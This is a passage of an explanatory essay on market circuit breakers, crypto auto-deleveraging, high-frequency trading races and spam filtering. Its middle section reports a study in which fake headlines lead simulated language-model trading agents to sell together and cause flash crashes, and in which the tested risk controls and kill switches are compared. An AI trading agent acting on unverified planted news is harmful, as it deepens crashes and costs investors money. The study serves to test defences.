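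The group found no sign of a magnet effect. Prices never reached the 13% threshold, and on 11 March the index fell 6.07% and then turned back before reaching the 7% threshold. The evidence is thin, though, because the index had fallen by 6% on only five days since Limit Up-Limit Down began, and on four of them it went on to 7%. On 16 March it did so within a second of the opening, so there was no approach to the threshold to study. No fall came near 20%, where the theory suggests the effect would be strongest, and the group drew no conclusion about that threshold.

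Individual trades and quotes provide a better test. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), the exchanges' trade body, used them to study the same four halts and found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just beforehand, which counts against a panic. Chen and colleagues, however, report that market data support their model, including its prediction that volatility rises near the threshold. The two findings may be compatible, because when traders hold back, fewer orders are waiting to absorb each sale, and the price can become more volatile without anyone rushing to sell.

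*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after trading resumed. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest, which is roughly what a halt is for. Hui Chen nonetheless asked, in an interview with MIT Sloan, whether the market needed to pause so often during "a major fundamental shock". The flash crash had reversed within minutes, but in March 2020 investors had good reason to think that companies were worth less, and a 15-minute halt could not change that.

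### Crypto liquidations on 10 October 2025

Cryptocurrency exchanges operate around the clock under their own rules, with no common trading halt. Much of the trading is in perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. Traders put up collateral worth only part of their position. If a trader puts up $10,000 for a $100,000 bet that a coin will rise, a 10% fall wipes out the collateral.

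The exchange tries to close the position before that point, a step called liquidation. Its sales can push the price down and force the liquidation of other positions, much like a cascade of stop-loss orders. If the price falls 13% before the exchange finds a buyer, the trader has lost $13,000, and somebody has to cover the missing $3,000. As a last resort, many exchanges use automatic deleveraging, in which a program closes some or all of the winning traders' positions to cover the shortfall. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) describes these closures as irreversible.

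On 10 October 2025, prices fell quickly across many coins. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) reconstructs the events on one exchange, Hyperliquid. For the coins in the study, deleveraging closed positions worth $2.047 billion that day. It partly or fully closed a large number of accounts between 21:16 and 21:21 UTC. One wave of closures totaled $177 million and another $93 million. These figures measure the size of the positions; the traders' losses were probably much smaller.

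*Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) cites reports that other large exchanges, including Binance, also used deleveraging. News reports often used the data company CoinGlass's total of about $19 billion for the whole market. That total counts liquidations of losing positions, so it isn't comparable with Hyperliquid's $2.047 billion. It is also a rough estimate, because exchanges do not publish every liquidation.

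Deleveraging can hurt even a careful trader. Suppose someone owns $100,000 of a coin and protects it with a $100,000 bet that the price will fall. The coin drops 20%, and the bet gains the $20,000 that the coins have lost. Then the exchange closes the bet to cover other people's losses. If the coin falls another 20%, the owner loses $16,000 with no bet to offset it. The rule is public, so in a sense the owner agreed to it, but the owner had no part in the other people's losses.

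After the 2010 crash, officials had the evening to decide which trades to cancel. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* explains that crypto exchanges usually cannot recover money later from traders who hold their own assets, so they need a rule that restores the balance immediately. Deleveraging protects an exchange from insolvency, which would hurt far more of its customers. A halt on one exchange might not have helped much, because prices would have kept moving elsewhere while its customers could not trade.

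### Races and batch auctions

Speed also costs investors money on days when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a market maker in New York offers a share at $100.00, and a jump in Chicago futures makes it worth $100.10. The market maker's program sends a message to cancel the offer, while several other programs send orders to buy at the old price. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival, so if a buy order arrives before the cancellation, the market maker loses ten cents a share to the buyer. This happens often because the market maker's one message is racing against many. To cover these losses, the market maker charges everyone slightly more to trade.

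Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied these races in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015) by measuring price gaps between the E-mini and the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500. A typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each gap hardly changed. Firms had spent heavily to compete for the same profits, including about $300 million on a cable that cut the round trip between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13. This is a wasteful equilibrium like the contest that Bichler and colleagues analyse, and it looks stable because no firm could stop spending on its own without losing its races.

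Their remedy was to replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price, much as it does when it reopens a share after a pause. A firm 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) faster than its rivals would benefit only if the news arrived in the last thousandth of the interval. At any other time, the market maker could cancel its outdated offer before the auction. Even if it failed to, buyers competing for its shares in the same auction would bid the price up towards $100.10. The market maker would then lose little, so it could charge ordinary investors less.

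Ordinary market data lack most of the evidence for these races because they exclude messages that arrived too late. Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill obtained those messages from the London Stock Exchange for 43 trading days in 2015. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), they found about one race a minute in a typical share from the FTSE 100, an index of large UK companies. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. Races made up about a fifth of trading volume, and six firms won more than 80% of the races.

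The average race was worth only about £2. Spread over all trading, the cost came to about 42p on a £10,000 trade. The study estimates that ending the races would cut investors' cost of trading by about 17%, and that races in shares worldwide were worth around $5 billion a year. The worldwide figure could be well off because it extrapolates from nine weeks in London to very different markets. A pension fund pays this cost year after year, in amounts too small to notice on a single trade, and it doesn't trigger circuit breakers.

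Batch auctions would do little about a crash like the one in 2010, when a large sale went on for about 20 minutes. They would also make every trader wait slightly longer, and an exchange that adopted them alone might lose customers to its rivals. Some exchanges have tried smaller changes. IEX, a US exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds so that it can update certain prices before a faster trader can exploit them. But exchanges also make money by selling the fast connections that racing firms need. In a later paper with Robin Lee, Budish and Shim argue that this gives exchanges little reason to end the races on their own.

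## Language-model trading agents in a simulated market

Some of the newest trading programs use a language model to read prices and news and then decide whether to buy or sell. They are far too slow to win races measured in microseconds. TradingAgents, the most widely used academic design, takes more than four minutes per decision, partly because copies of the model first debate it in the roles of analysts, a risk team and a trader. Ordinary investors can already use such agents. By September 2026, the US broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents.

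*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviews 15 published designs for language-model trading agents. None of the papers describes a way to stop trading without waiting for the model to reason. Seven of the teams had released their code, and none of it enforces a limit on losses or holdings outside the model. The QuantAgent paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the released code contains neither. These are research prototypes, and none of the seven can place an order until someone connects it to a broker.

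Conventional trading programs have to meet a higher standard. US rules require brokers to block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and EU rules require algorithmic traders to have a control that can cancel all their unfilled orders. The SEC's first case under the US rule was against Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes in August 2012 while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million.

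To estimate the damage the missing limits might cause, Wang and Saxena measured how three language models trade, then filled a simulated market with agents that trade the same way.

### How the models responded to news

The three models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek's V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each was shown 108 market snapshots three times and had to answer buy, sell or hold each time. A snapshot gave recent prices and a position of 300 shares, with either no news or one unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. The snapshots covered three companies and nine price changes over five minutes, ranging from a 6% fall to a 6% rise. The investor had just bought the shares in half of the snapshots and was already down 3% in the other half.

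DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the headline, and Luna sold in 77% of cases. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole position. Without a headline, Luna never traded, while DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% and the investor was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if the position was new, but sometimes sold if it was losing. Selling on bad news can start a crash, which selling on falling prices can then deepen.

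Wang and Saxena also tried four hoaxes that had moved real markets. In 2000, a fake press release took $2.2 billion off the value of the technology company Emulex in 16 minutes. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press (AP) news agency's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. US shares lost $136 billion within minutes, as automated systems traded on the headline before anyone had checked it. The other two were a 2022 tweet from an account impersonating the drug company Eli Lilly and a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon.

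All three models sold on the Emulex press release every time. DeepSeek and Gemini sold on the AP tweet and the Pentagon report in at least 90% of cases. Luna held in 318 of 324 cases, usually with a note that the news needed confirmation.

Gemini's response to the AP tweet depended on whether the tweet named Barack Obama. In the main test, the researchers replaced his name in the original with "the President", and Gemini sold in 96% of cases. With his name restored, it sold in only 28%, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. Gemini seems to have recalled the event rather than assessed the claim, which would not help against a new hoax. Luna's caution looks more useful, although Luna showed none with the press release and usually none with the SEC headline.

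### From single decisions to a crash

The simulated market has one share, worth $100, and runs for an hour. "Value traders" buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above. For every dollar the price falls, they buy another 80 shares a second. Each agent manages 300 shares for one investor and decides every 240 seconds, with the agents' turns spread across the cycle. It buys or sells as often as the real model did in similar conditions. Wang and Saxena ran the hour 50 times for each setting, with up to 800 agents and one of three shocks at minute ten:

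- a fake headline, which lowers the price by only 0.1% when no agents are present
- a program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, which lowers it by 2.6%
- an "outside crash" on the scale of 2010, in which a program sells 220,000 shares over five minutes and the price falls 9.2%

Steady selling pushes the price down until the value traders buy as fast as others sell. The smaller program sells 200 shares a second, so the price has to fall $2.50, which is close to the simulated result. Four hundred agents also hold 120,000 shares in total, but the 14 in 15 that receive the headline all sell within about four minutes. That is about 470 shares a second, so the price has to fall nearly $6. The average low point was deeper still, at 9.6%, probably because the orders arrive in uneven bunches and each sale moves the price more once the market is volatile.

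Wang and Saxena count any fall of 5% or more as a flash crash. The headline caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% of runs with 200, and every run with 300 or more. Results for the other two models were similar. In one run with 400 agents, the price held steady for four minutes after the headline, then dropped to about $91 and recovered within minutes. With 400 agents, the investors lost 5.2% of their holdings on average. Anyone who had bet against the share before posting the headline could have profited without hacking any agents.

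The other failures happened without a hoax. The smaller sell program became a flash crash in 94% of runs with 300 DeepSeek agents, because the agents joined the selling once they were losing money. In the outside crash, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%. When they made decisions every 60 seconds instead of every 240, the fall reached 35.9%, because they sold sooner and left the value traders less time to absorb the shares. Luna agents made no difference to either shock.

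The simulated market recovers quickly partly because its value traders know what the share is worth and keep buying however far it falls. In the 2010 crash, many professional buyers left the market. The simulation also counts only the losses of investors who own agents, and it doesn't include savers with their own stop-loss orders, who were among the bystanders in the real crash.

### The controls, one by one

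The table gives Wang and Saxena's average deepest fall, in per cent, with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Control | Fake headline | Sell program | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents, for comparison | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Agents with no controls | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Exchange pause | 8.2 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| Second source for news | 0.1 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Hard loss limits | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Fast path | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
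| Fast path and hard limits | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |

The exchange pause is Limit Up-Limit Down, which stops trading in a share that stays at the edge of its moving price band. It never started in the 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents, or in 1,500 runs with the older hoaxes. The agents' orders arrive over four minutes, so the reference price, a five-minute average, falls along with the share price. If the price slides steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes, its average over the past five minutes is $96.80 and the bottom of a 5% band is $91.96, so the share has lost 8% without touching the edge. The pause did start about twice a run in the outside crash, and it prevented some of the extra damage.

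Requiring a second source before an agent acts on news eliminated the headline's effect. The rule had no effect on the other two shocks, where the agents were reacting to prices. It also depends on the second source being independent, and news outlets often copy one another. When the check failed for half of 400 agents, the headline still crashed the market in 88% of runs. Checking only who published an item would probably not have caught the four historical hoaxes, which came through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service.

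The hard limits cap each agent at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full position. They run outside the model and use the broker's prices, so nothing the model reads can change them. The limits kept the agents from deepening the outside crash and nearly did the same with the sell program. They were less effective against the headline because the agents sold before they had lost anything, and 6% of those runs still crashed.

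Wang and Saxena replaced the halt at the limit with an ordinary stop-loss, which sells the position after a 3% loss. This change caused the share price to fall by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks, in the kind of cascade that Chicago's five-second pause was designed to prevent. If all 400 agents sold their 120,000 shares at once, the price would fall by $48 even in a calm market, and each share sold lowers the price more as the market becomes volatile.

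A fast path is a simple safety rule that acts without waiting for an AI model to reason. In this experiment, it froze the agents' new orders for ten minutes when the price fell within a minute by more than three standard deviations of the share's normal one-minute movement. Based on the simulation's settings, that is roughly 20 cents on a $100 share, compared with about $5 for the exchange's band. The rule therefore froze most of the agents' orders before they could reach the market, and it worked against all three shocks. However, it did not block stop-loss sales, which bypassed it. Even with the fast path on, the outside crash became a collapse in all 150 runs with stop-losses.

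Such a sensitive rule also has false positives. One agent's sale of 300 shares moves a calm market by 12 cents, so a couple of ordinary orders close together can trigger the rule. In an hour with no shock, it froze 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average. It froze Gemini agents 2.4 times, or for about 24 minutes of the hour, because they trade more. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations cut the number of freezes to 0.2 and 1.5. With the hard limits also in place, the deepest fall in each shock was still within 1.5 percentage points of the fall with no agents.

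Gemini agents also traded less than half as much in calm hours under both controls. The main reason seems to have been the 300-share cap, which stopped them from buying more. With a cap of 600 shares, they traded as much as they had without controls, and the protection was almost unchanged.

A freeze could trap investors in a share whose price should fall. Wang and Saxena tested this by cutting the share's true value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their investors did worse than if they had held on. With the fast path and hard limits, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value. But the simulation has no investor who needs cash that afternoon, and a ten-minute freeze would hurt such an investor more.

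Firms' own kill switches made matters worse in 2010 because they took professional buyers out of a falling market. In the simulation, the kill switches stop sellers instead, and the value traders have none. If trading agents replaced many of the buyers that a real market relies on, freezing them all at once could do the same harm as in 2010. The experiment's closest test of this halved the number of value traders. In that version, the outside crash reached 18.4% without any agents, and with agents present the controls could at best return it to about that level.

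### How far the result carries

The experiment is simplified, with a single share, no market makers, and agents that are a bare version of the published designs. When Wang and Saxena gave two of the models a fuller prompt, with summaries from analysts and a warning from a risk manager, the models still sold on most bad headlines. In another check, Luna made every agent's decision in the ten minutes after the headline, instead of the agents following its earlier answers. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and all 5 with 400, the same as before.

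The number of agents needed is much less certain. In this market, selling about $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%, which suggests a thinly traded company. It took 1,500 agents to reliably crash a market five times deeper. Wang and Saxena point out that this is only about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts, but those accounts would all have to hold the same stock and follow the same model. The number would presumably be far higher for the largest companies.

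Wang and Saxena varied the settings one at a time, and 400 agents crashed the market in every headline run under all but one of the variations. Mixing the three models did not help, since all of them tend to sell on the headline. Giving the agents five different investor personalities, such as a cautious retiree and a day trader, did not help either, although with 200 agents it cut crashes to 4% of runs. The exception was giving each agent its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes, which cut crashes with 400 agents to 13% of runs. This version is probably more realistic, because real agents do not share a clock. A crash then takes more agents, but 600 still caused one in 97% of runs.

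The agents in this experiment were slow but still unsafe, which complicates the many accounts of the 2010 crash that treat speed as the danger. They took four minutes over a decision that a high-frequency trader would make in microseconds. Their selling did not trigger the exchange pause because they were slow and alike. It was too gradual to push the price to the edge of the band, but still more than the buyers could absorb. Speed still matters, since faster agents made the outside crash much worse.

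Gong (2026) makes a similar argument in general terms in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*. Gong expects the risk to the financial system to depend less on the models' intelligence than on how much they differ and how closely their trading is linked. The paper offers a theoretical framework, and its small study of market data does not test this claim.

### The Bank of England and market-wide switches

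The Bank of England has grown more concerned about trading agents over the past year. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). Three months later, a parliamentary committee criticised the Bank and another regulator for a "wait-and-see approach" (Computer Weekly, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*). By April 2026 the Bank was planning tests of herding, in which many traders make the same move at once and deepen a fall (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

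Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in a speech on 30 June that agents responding similarly to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress" (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). She said trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She also thought it unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does.

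The Bank is studying herding with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The aim is to find out what makes the models' decisions more or less alike. The work is still under way. It concerns how managers divide money between investments, so it may reveal little about crashes that last a few minutes.

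Breeden said this research could also explore whether regulators need a new kind of circuit breaker or kill switch that could restrict or halt all trading if malfunctioning AI models set off a crash. In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). In November Hall warned that trading agents might collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published later that month, recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them.

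Wang and Saxena's results suggest that a market-wide switch would be hard to design. A switch that relied on price bands like those of Limit Up-Limit Down could miss a slow crash. One as sensitive as their fast path would probably stop ordinary trading many times a day, and it would shut out the buyers whose purchases ended each crash in the simulation. Their freeze worked because it stopped only the agents. To copy it across a market, exchanges or brokers would need to know which orders come from AI agents. Many firms may not have a way to freeze even their own models. Wang and Saxena cite a 2026 survey of 230 US banking professionals, which found that 72% of banks lacked kill switches or failure-reporting procedures for AI.

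## Spam filters and the legitimate mail they block

Spammers and spam filters have adapted to each other for more than two decades without anything like a flash crash. By most estimates, spam still makes up about half of all email, and filters keep nearly all of it out of inboxes. They also block some legitimate mail every day, and the sender often doesn't find out.

Spam persists because it costs almost nothing to send. In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) put the response rate at 15 per million at best, compared with 3,000 per million for a mailed catalogue. Most of the burden falls on the recipients. If a million people each spend a second deleting a message, they lose about 278 hours between them.

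### Word statistics and disguised words

Graham spent about six months writing filter rules by hand. Filtering on the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam, but also 1.2% of his legitimate mail. The last few per cent of spam were much harder to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail.

Graham then tried a statistical filter. It counted how often each word appeared in about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 legitimate ones, and used the counts to estimate the probability that a message containing the word was spam. To score a new message, it combined the probabilities of the 15 words furthest from 50%. In one of his examples, "promotion" had a probability of 99% and "sorry" about 8%. If the filter scored a message on those two words alone, the result would be 0.99 × 0.08 / (0.99 × 0.08 + 0.01 × 0.92), or just under 90%. Graham blocked only messages that scored above 90%, so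 this one would get through.

Paul Graham considered losing a legitimate message about ten times as bad as receiving a spam, so his spam filter counted every word in legitimate mail twice. On his own mail it missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked nothing legitimate. *Better Bayesian Filtering* reports that a 1998 filter by Pantel and Lin caught 92% of spam with 1.16% false positives, while Graham's caught 99.5% with less than 0.03%. At those rates, someone who gets 100 legitimate messages a week would lose more than one a week to the older filter, and at most one every seven or eight months to Graham's.

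Spammers began to disguise words, for example by replacing a letter with a digit. Graham expected this to backfire, because the disguised spelling appears only in spam, which makes it stronger evidence of spam than the original word. Spammers also put their text into images, which a program that counts words cannot read. Filter makers added software to recognise letters in images, and spammers responded by blurring the letters. Another trick was to pad a message with innocent words, such as "sorry" in the example above.

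### What happens when both sides adapt

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated the contest between spammers and filters as a game. They used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams that the list had received. The simulated spammer knew exactly how the filter worked and could add up to 20 words to each message or, in another version, replace up to 20 words with synonyms. They then built a filter that predicted which changes a spammer would make and checked messages for them. The table gives the errors when blocking a good message counts as ten times worse than missing a spam.

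| Filter and spammer | Spam missed, of 481 | Good mail blocked, of 2,412 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, unaltered spam | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, added words | 481 | 2 |
| Filter that expects added words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary filter, synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Filter that expects synonyms | 164 | 1 |

The ordinary filter missed every spam message once the spammer added words. A filter designed to account for this did as well as if the spam were unaltered, and it blocked slightly less legitimate mail. A clever spammer rarely sends a message that looks like ordinary spam, so a message that does is more likely to be legitimate.

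Dalvi and colleagues then let the spammer and the filter keep adapting to each other. When the spammer's tactic was adding words, the two cycled like players in matching pennies and never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. The spammer added words that were common in good mail, so the filter learned to associate those words with spam. After the spammer dropped them, the filter stopped associating them with spam, and the spammer used them again.

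The swings stayed within limits, though, and the filter that anticipated the spammer did better than an ordinary one in every round. The model's spammer stops altering a message when the changes cost more than delivery is worth. Real spammers have a similar limit, since a message with no sales pitch or link earns nothing. Wrongly blocking one email also doesn't usually cause a filter to block more, whereas one forced sale in a falling market can cause another. These are probably the main reasons email has not had a crash.

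The experiment leaves out much, including the spammer's ignorance of how the filter works. In *“In vivo” spam filtering*, Fawcett (2004) complained that researchers generally treated spam as a fixed set of texts to sort, when real spam keeps changing.

### Blocklists and sender reputation

Spammers can rewrite a message more easily than they can find a new server with a clean record, so mail providers score each sending address and domain (the part of an email address after the @ sign) on its past behaviour, including how often recipients have reported its mail as spam. Many also consult blocklists, shared lists of internet addresses that have sent spam. A receiving server can look up an address and refuse the connection before any of the message arrives.

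A spammer who rents a server can often move to a nearby address within minutes, so some blocklists cover whole ranges. If three addresses in a range of 256 send spam, mail servers that use the list can also reject legitimate mail from the other 253. Blocklist operators sometimes do this deliberately, so that the other customers will press the hosting company to remove the spammers. UCEPROTECT, a blocklist operator, publishes one list that covers all of a network provider's addresses once enough of them have sent spam. It warns that rejecting mail using this list will probably hurt innocent users.

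Mail providers have also blocked address ranges themselves. In the winter of 2004–05, the US internet provider Verizon blocked mail from large parts of Europe to try to stop spam. It later settled a lawsuit over the legitimate messages its customers had missed.

### Authentication and Yahoo's mailing-list problem

Email originally let anyone put any address in the "From" line, so spammers could impersonate a bank or a friend. The technical remedy has three parts. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature, which usually becomes invalid if someone changes the message in transit. DMARC checks that SPF or DKIM has confirmed the same domain that the reader sees in the "From" line. It also lets the domain's owner ask receivers to do nothing about messages that fail, quarantine them (usually in the spam folder), or reject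 them.

In April 2014 Yahoo asked receivers to reject any message from a Yahoo address that failed the check. This blocked forgeries, but it also blocked mail from discussion lists, which pass each member's message on to all the others. The list sends the message from its own server, so SPF no longer confirms the author's domain. Most lists also add a footer or a subject-line tag, which breaks the DKIM signature. Spam Resource's *Run an email discussion list?* (2014) warned that very few subscribers would now receive a Yahoo member's post.

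People who had never used Yahoo could also lose their mailing-list subscriptions. When a subscriber's mail provider rejected a Yahoo member's post, the list software could treat the subscriber's address as invalid and remove it. *RFC 7960* (Martin, Lear and colleagues, 2016), a document from the internet standards body IETF, describes this as one of several ways DMARC breaks legitimate mail.

Network operators argued over whether Yahoo had known that its DMARC policy would break mailing lists. Dave Crocker called the breakage the result of "an informed corporate choice". Sullivan (2014), in *Yahoo DMARC breakage*, replied that DMARC's own website recommended it for "everyone", with no prominent warning about domains whose users post to lists. Grooten (2014), in *Yahoo's DMARC policy wreaks havoc among mailing lists*, thought it likely, as the email expert Al Iverson had suggested, that too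 few people used mailing lists for Yahoo to worry about them when spammers were abusing its domain so heavily. Either way, list operators had to repair the damage from a policy that protected Yahoo.

Most mailing lists now replace the author's address in the "From" line with one of their own. This gets the mail delivered but can make replying to the author harder. Martin and colleagues note that it may also partly defeat the purpose of DMARC, since the reader no longer sees the author's domain. Lists could instead turn away members whose domains have a strict DMARC policy, but those members may reasonably complain that they are being unfairly excluded.

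The IETF published a revised DMARC standard on 20 May 2026 (*IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification*, 2026). It advises against reject policies for domains whose users might post to mailing lists. It also forbids receivers to reject a message solely because of such a policy. If they have no other reason to reject it, they should quarantine it. But in *RFC 9989*, the standard's main document, Herr and Levine (2026) doubt that this advice will change much. They report that few receivers make allowances for lists and that list operators treat the workarounds as "a fact of life".

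This looks like a stable equilibrium. If a mailing list stopped rewriting sender addresses, some of its mail would be rejected again. A provider that dropped its reject policy would expose its users to forgery and gain little, because the lists have already adapted. Engineers have spent a decade on technical fixes, but none is in wide use.

### Moving first

A spammer can open an account with a mail provider and test messages on the filter before sending millions of them. The filter's designer therefore has to choose first, knowing that the spammer will respond. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, argue that this model suits spam filtering better than a Nash equilibrium, in which each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. A filter based on a Nash equilibrium may do very badly if the spammer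 doesn't behave as the calculation assumes.

Researchers trained spam filters on small samples of old mail from four collections and tested them on later mail. In the three collections that each covered several years, filters that accounted for how spammers would respond outperformed ordinary ones. In the fourth, which covered only about three months, most of the filters performed about equally well, presumably because the spam had hardly changed.

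They also calculated how much senders would alter their messages to get past the filter. When changes carried a heavy penalty, senders altered about 1.7 words per spam and left legitimate mail alone. At the lightest penalty they tried, senders altered about 32 words per spam and 3 per legitimate message. Brückner and Scheffer point out that most honest people don't write with filters in mind, but newsletter senders have to.

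*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) generalised the problem to any decision that people can prepare for. A "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. A "Contestant" can then change their details, and does so if acceptance is worth more to them than the money or effort the change takes. The Jury wants its decisions to be right about the details before any change. In the paper's example, a school favours children from homes with many books because such children tend to do well. Parents who know this can buy books that nobody in the home will read.

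Suppose a school wants to admit families with more than 100 books, a place is worth $200 to a family, and a book costs $4. A family will buy up to 49 books to get in, but not 50, because 50 would cost as much as the place is worth. The school can therefore require 150 books. A family with 101 books will buy the 49 it needs, and a family with 100 won't buy any. The school then admits only the families it wants, but a family that deserved a place all along has to spend $196 on books it buys only to get in.

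Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost the social burden and define it as the average amount that people who deserve acceptance would have to spend to get it. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, an institution can improve on a rule that ignores gaming only by increasing this burden. The Stackelberg rule, which the institution sets first in anticipation of how people will respond, gives it the most accurate decisions but puts the greatest burden on the people it judges. Nash equilibria include less demanding rules, so moving first can make things worse for honest people.

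The burden is also unequal. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Raising the score needed for a loan therefore widened the gap between the two groups' burdens. Milli and colleagues also point out that grammatical errors in a job application may be a sign of carelessness in a native speaker, but careful applicants writing in a second language make them too. A mail filter that treats clumsy English as a sign of spam would similarly misjudge legitimate mail from people writing in a second language.

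The proof assumes that the institution keeps using the same evidence and only changes how strict it is. Better evidence can reduce both kinds of error, as it did when Graham replaced his handwritten rules with word statistics. Designers can also use the method in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) to trade some accuracy for a lower burden.

Keeping the rule secret is a less reliable answer. Hardt and colleagues note that rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) adds that secrecy can mislead the institution too, because it no longer knows what people think the rule is.

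### What the provider leaves out

This example uses invented figures. A mail provider receives 100 million legitimate messages and 100 million spam messages, and can choose between two filter settings. Setting A misses 1% of the spam and blocks 0.05% of the legitimate mail. The stricter Setting B misses 0.5% of the spam and blocks 0.2% of the legitimate mail. Each missed spam message costs the provider 1 cent in complaints and lost customers. Each blocked legitimate message costs the provider 2 cents and the sender 20 cents.

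| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Spam missed | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Good mail blocked | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Provider's cost | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Senders' loss | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Total | $21,000 | $49,000 |

The provider prefers B, which saves it $2,000 but raises the total cost to everyone by $28,000. It can choose B without being careless or hostile to senders, because their loss is an external cost and most of them are not its customers. The makers of AI systems that check other AI systems face a similar temptation if someone else bears the losses from false alarms.

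B saves the provider $5,000 on missed spam but blocks 150,000 more good messages than A, so B is cheaper for the provider as long as each blocked message costs it less than 3.3 cents. If the provider had to bear even a tenth of the senders' loss, each blocked message would cost it 4 cents and it would choose A.

Both settings are far better than no filter. Without one, the 100 million spams would cost $1 million at the same 1 cent each. Even if each spam took only one second to deal with, setting A would save recipients 27,500 hours. Real filters also stop fraud and malicious software. The harm to senders is a reason to choose the settings more carefully, but not to switch the filter off.

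### Small senders and language models

Since February 2024 Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, to offer an easy way to unsubscribe, and to keep spam complaints below 0.3%. Google permanently classifies a domain as a bulk sender once it sends about 5,000 messages in a day to personal Gmail accounts. Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for its consumer mail services in 2025.

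Legitimate senders can meet these rules, and people trying to leave marketing lists benefit from them. But compliance costs about the same however much mail someone sends. A setup cost of $400 would be 4 cents a message for a club that sends 10,000 and almost nothing for a retailer that sends 100 million. Some requirements, including basic authentication, apply to small senders as well. One complaint about a newsletter with 200 readers is a rate of 0.5%, though it is unclear how strictly providers apply the limit to such small numbers. In Milli and colleagues' terms, small senders are a group for whom acceptance costs more.

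With language models, a spammer can easily send each recipient a different message in fluent English, so clumsy grammar is no longer much of a clue that a message is spam. Researchers working with the security company Barracuda estimated that AI had written about half of the spam the company detected in April 2025. Defenders also use language models. Google reported in late 2024 that one trained on spam and fraud had helped Gmail block 20% more spam.

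Graham wrote in 2002 that spammers could beat his filter only by making their mail indistinguishable from a person's ordinary mail. He thought this would be very hard. Language models have made it much easier, but they do not give a spammer a trusted domain or a server with a good record. Filters will probably rely more on the sender's history as the wording becomes less informative, which would hurt legitimate senders who have no history. Brückner and Scheffer's calculation suggests another harm, since legitimate senders also altered their mail when rewriting was easy.

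### Undoing a mistake

A spam folder makes a false positive reversible. The recipient can find the message, move it to the inbox and help correct the filter by marking it as "not spam". But Graham noticed that people with very good filters stop checking what the filters catch. In the example above, the folder under setting A holds one good message for every 1,980 spams, so a recipient checking one message a second would spend 33 minutes looking for it. Under setting B there is one for about every 500. Even if finding a good message saved its sender the whole 20 cents, recipients would have to find more than 14 in every 15 for B to be the better choice overall.

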